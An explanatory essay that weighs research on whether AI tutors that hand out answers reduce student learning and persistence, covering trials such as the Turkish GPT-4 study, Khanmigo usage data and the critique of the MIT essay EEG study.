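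Researchers would randomly assign students to the tutor or the textbook, then test them on new problems some weeks later without AI. They would also have to count the students who gave up on the tutor. Otherwise, if only the most curious students kept using it, researchers would mistake the effect of their curiosity for the effect of the tutor.

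## Do AI tutors that give answers teach students to depend on them?

Ming's rule that AI tutors should never give the answer rests on a warning about students who get answers on request. The warning has four steps:

1. A student who can get an answer at once makes less effort to find it.
2. Less effort means less learning.
3. With repetition, asking for the answer becomes a habit.
4. Over years, the habit weakens the student's ability to think.

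Ming worries that shallow use of AI will become the default and that people will stop checking their own thinking. But she told UC San Diego Today that a child who asks an AI for one answer isn't "doomed", that thinking deeply all the time would be exhausting, and that decline is "more like a lifestyle issue".

Ming objects to the common reply that people once worried about calculators too, because AI can do the whole assignment. Her objection is sound, but how far it holds depends on the lesson as well as the tool. A calculator does the whole assignment in a class on long division, but in a physics class it takes over work that the lesson isn't about. A chatbot can do nearly all of almost any written assignment, so it can take over whatever the lesson is meant to teach.

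### Ready answers and effort

The largest body of evidence on effort comes from ALEKS, an adaptive maths platform that more than four million students use each year. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.2 million records of students working on its exercises between 2015 and 2025. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds, but a graph problem is harder to give to a chatbot because they have to read and manipulate a plot on the screen. If students were using AI to skip work, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to graph problems after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

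Among college students, relative time on word problems fell by 2.8 per cent a quarter, which compounds to about 27 per cent over eleven quarters. It fell by 31 per cent among high school students and 9 per cent among middle school students, with no detectable change among fifth-graders. This pattern fits AI use, since older students have more freedom to use it.

To check whether students had simply become quicker at word problems, the researchers looked at a college placement test that some students take under supervision and others take alone. Unsupervised students sped up on word problems by about 12 per cent relative to graph problems, while supervised students did not speed up. The data don't record who used AI, but students who had become better at word problems should have been quicker in both settings.

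AI can also increase students' effort when a teacher builds the assignment around it. *A Tutorial on Teaching Data Analytics with Generative AI* (2024) describes homework in which a guided study session with a chatbot replaced a long, dry problem set. Students studied longer and did better on quizzes.

### What students can do without the AI

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested whether nearly a thousand high school students learned as much when they practised with AI. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published the trial in 2025. According to PsyPost, it took place at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023 and covered four 90-minute maths sessions. Some students practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints but withheld answers, and some without AI. All of them then took an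 exam without AI. The table compares each AI group with the students who practised without it.

| Tool during practice | Practice score | Later exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot with guardrails | 127% higher | About the same |

A 17 per cent drop would turn a mark of 60 into about 50. This drop is the best evidence for Ming's claim that students learn less when they can get answers on request, and it shows how badly homework scores can mislead a teacher. But the findings support a narrower view than hers, because the guardrails only prevented harm. KQED reports that students who had used the guarded tutor did no better on the test than those who had practised on their own.

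GPT-4 made more mistakes in maths than current models do, so wrong answers may have caused part of the harm. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues removed that possibility by using GPT-5 and giving it the solution to every problem. In their first randomised experiment, people recruited online worked through twelve fraction problems with or without the AI, then did three more without it. Those who had used the AI solved 57 per cent of the last three, compared with 74 per cent for the others.

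Some of that gap came from how the researchers screened participants. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the comparison group lost more of its weakest members. In a second experiment, the researchers screened everyone with a short test before anyone could use AI. The gap shrank to six percentage points (71 per cent against 77 per cent), which is still more than chance would easily explain.

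In that second experiment, 61 per cent of the people with AI said they mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without AI. The groups had started with similar scores. People chose how to use the AI, so this is weaker evidence than the main comparison, but it matches Ming's distinction between people who copy an answer and people who keep thinking.

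The ALEKS data suggest that the effect extends beyond experiments. Rismanchian and colleagues found that the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems on supervised questions that the software assigned at random. The true fall in the odds could be from 2 to 44 per cent. If 60 per cent of students would once have answered correctly, a 25 per cent fall in the odds would reduce that to about 53 per cent. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85 per cent, which would raise the same 60 per cent to about 74. A college that looked only at unsupervised scores would conclude that its students were improving.

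### Tutors that ask questions

Newer trials are more encouraging about tutors like the one Ming recommends. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial that Google and the maths platform Eedi ran with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform showed a written hint or opened a chat with either a human tutor or LearnLM, a model that Google had tuned for teaching and prompted to ask guiding questions. Human tutors checked every message LearnLM drafted and approved 76 per cent of them after changing at most two characters.

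Pupils got the first question on the next topic right 66.2 per cent of the time after a chat with LearnLM, 60.7 per cent after a human tutor and 56.2 per cent after a written hint. LearnLM's lead over human tutors is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of −1.4 to 12.4 percentage points, but its lead over hints is much more certain. However, an expert supervised every LearnLM chat, which most schools could not afford.

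A college study of a similar tutor is less conclusive. In *We designed an AI tutor that helps college students reason*, which Fortune (2026) also published, Babaei-Balderlou and Shakya describe a macroeconomics course with 140 students in four sections. Their chatbot, Macro Buddy, answered questions with questions. If a student asked why lower prices might increase spending, it might ask what happens to purchasing power when prices fall. After the first exam, the researchers randomly assigned each section to study alone or in groups, with or without Macro Buddy.

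Scores fell in every section on the second exam. On the third, the section that combined Macro Buddy with group discussion did best, and students who worked alone with Macro Buddy did better than those who worked alone without it. But each method was used in only one section, so the differences may have come from some sections having stronger students rather than from the methods.

Both trials support Ming's claim that a tutor can teach by asking questions. Because neither included an AI that gave answers, they can't show that asking works better than explaining. A Carnegie Mellon discrete maths course offered both kinds of tool. According to Edtech Insiders' *Balancing the Equation*, students who made more use of a chatbot that would give answers if pushed did worse in exams, while those who made more use of a proof reviewer that only flagged mistakes did better. But this may be because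 students who were already lost had more reason to push for an answer. The Hechinger Report says that tutors designed to withhold answers haven't consistently beaten learning without AI.

### The MIT essay study

Ming's warning also concerns what happens in students' heads while they work. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays over three sessions. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third had no tools. The ChatGPT group had the weakest brain connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different regions is linked. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them.

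Eighteen people returned for a fourth session and swapped conditions. Those who had been using ChatGPT now wrote without it, and their brain connectivity was still reduced in two frequency bands. Kosmyna and colleagues interpret their results as a sign of accumulating "cognitive debt".

The statistics are too weak to support that conclusion. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculated that the design needed about 159 participants. They also found that the study had run up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings without clearly explaining how it corrected for running so many. At the usual threshold of 5 per cent, 1,000 tests of effects that don't exist would produce about fifty "significant" results by chance. The original paper also contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session.

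The memory result is stronger but less surprising. People who let ChatGPT write a sentence have less reason to remember its wording, and they may still understand the argument. Stanković and colleagues point out that the search-engine group quoted their essays just as well as the group with no tools did, which counts against the idea that any outside help builds up a debt. The study fits Ming's claim that people engage less when AI does the writing. It can't show lasting harm, because people who spend three sessions using ChatGPT also miss three sessions of practice writing without it.

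### From shortcut to habit

If asking for answers becomes a habit, each person should try less on their own as they use AI more. The closest experimental evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who measured how often participants skipped problems after losing access to the AI. Wrong guesses carried no penalty, so skipping suggests that participants didn't want to try. In the first experiment, people who had used AI skipped 20 per cent of the final problems, while the others skipped 11 per cent. In the second experiment, which was better controlled, the figures were 10 and 7 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. However, people in that experiment who had mainly asked the AI for answers skipped 13 per cent.

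This is a sign of reduced persistence after only 10 to 15 minutes, but the reduction may not last. The AI disappeared without warning just before the final problems, so some people may simply have been annoyed.

Time on ALEKS word problems fell each quarter, but that doesn't show that individual students became more dependent on AI. College students in 2025 were mostly different people from those in 2022, so the same trend would appear if more students started using AI each year, even if no individual became more dependent. *PAUSE* (2026) describes a survey of 666 people by Gerlich, in which those who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking, especially if they were young. That could be because people who dislike hard thinking use AI more to begin with.

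A school district could test directly whether tutors that give answers get students into the habit of relying on them. It could give randomly chosen classes such a tutor for a term, then offer every class the same optional tutor the next term and measure how long students worked before asking for help.

No known study has followed the same students for several years to find out whether AI use weakens their general reasoning, and ChatGPT has been public for only about four years. The trials have found missed learning, which is different from the "cognitive decline" Ming describes. A student who copied the answers in a unit on fractions never learned the skill, but can still go back and learn it.

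### When students avoid the tutor

A tutor that asks questions can help only the students who answer them. Khan Academy, an online learning nonprofit, launched an AI tutor called Khanmigo in 2023 and designed it to withhold answers, as Ming recommends. Three years later, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, told the education site Chalkbeat that "for a lot of students, it was a non-event". In the Miami Herald's reprint of the interview, *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, a geometry teacher says her students found Khanmigo frustrating because it made mistakes and wouldn't give away the answer. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports that around 15 per cent of students with access to Khanmigo engage with it.

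Providing class time for the tutor didn't solve the problem. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, ran a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where students who were behind in maths used Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial sessions. In the second year, 96 per cent of them messaged the tutor at least once. But the typical student messaged it in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. The researchers sorted the messages by type:

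| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Bare answers to Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% |
| Clicks on suggested prompts | 24.2% |
| Mathematical questions or reasoning | 14.5% |
| Low effort, such as "idk" or asking for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task, such as asking for a joke | 9.3% |

The programme did raise maths scores, by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. That is roughly what Khan Academy practice achieves without AI, so the tutor may have added nothing.

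Students ignore AI tutors for reasons other than withheld answers, though Ming's own Berkeley students did dislike a model that only asked questions. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) describes two Stanford trials of an AI reading tutor that elementary school pupils were supposed to use for an hour a week. They averaged between two and ten minutes, depending on the district and on whether someone was there to encourage them. The researchers don't know whether the pupils found the tutor dull or their teachers gave them other things to do. Khan compares Khanmigo to a tutor who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for students to ask for help, which most of them won't do.

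Making the tutor more visible may not be enough. When Khan Academy made Khanmigo's chat window open by default in January 2026, Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how much students used it. In a smaller experiment that Chalkbeat describes, the AI appeared unprompted and students had to answer correctly before moving on. They worked more slowly but more accurately, and did slightly better on a quiz without AI a week later, though the gain was too small to be sure of. Khan similarly writes in *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that Khan Academy had to make productive struggle "harder to sidestep".

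Friction can go too far even when students are taking part, so a good tutor has to know when to stop asking questions. In the LearnLM trial, 44 per cent of the human tutors' edits adjusted the pace to avoid exasperating pupils. One tutor described LearnLM going deeper into an answer that the child already understood, when the child just wanted to go.

### The case for giving answers

Ming's rule is stricter than the evidence supports. If a beginner doesn't know how to solve 3x + 5 = 20, a tutor's question about what to try next may not help them find a method. A worked solution shows them how to subtract 5 from both sides and then divide by 3. According to cognitive load theory, this lets beginners use their limited working memory to understand the steps instead of searching for them. As students become able to do the steps themselves, worked solutions help less and can hinder learning.

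An experiment with 274 people, reported in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, supports giving this kind of help. People who received worked solutions written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent for people who had no help. The solutions explained how to reach the answer as well as giving it, so they offered much more than a bare "x = 5" copied from a chatbot.

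The timing of an answer may matter as much as whether the student gets one. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, everyone who submitted a wrong answer then saw the correct solution, including people without AI. That group had to attempt or skip each problem first, and later did better than people who could ask the AI straight away.

Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp, also offers hints and questions before the solution. Oreopoulos and Low cite a 2024 study by Henkel and colleagues in eleven Ghanaian schools, where two sessions a week with Rori raised maths growth scores by about 0.36 standard deviations. A tutor could likewise ask for an attempt, give a hint, show a worked solution if the student is still stuck, and then set a similar problem to solve without help. This would break Ming's golden rule, but the student would still make the effort that the rule is meant to protect.

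The case for giving answers is strongest for students who have nobody else to ask. The Turkish trial took place in regular classrooms, and its results may not apply to a student at home who would otherwise give up. Brookings argues that AI could provide private tutoring of the kind once "available only to the privileged few". Khan, who has a product to promote, says that banning AI in schools would deny poorer students a tool while richer families kept paying for tutors.

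So far, though, giving students access to AI tutors has not been enough to reach those who need help most. In the Stanford reading trials, pupils who were already doing well were more likely to log on. Stanford SCALE Initiative's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?*, which summarises a 2026 research brief, reports that many students don't engage with AI tutors, and that adding human oversight improves engagement but not achievement. The strongest results have come from tools that help human tutors.

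One of these is Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies for a tutor to choose from or edit. The Stanford SCALE Initiative's *Research Notes* describes a trial with 1,000 elementary school pupils. Those whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was as much as 9 points with less experienced and lower-rated tutors. Tutors who had the tool were also more likely to ask pupils to explain their thinking.
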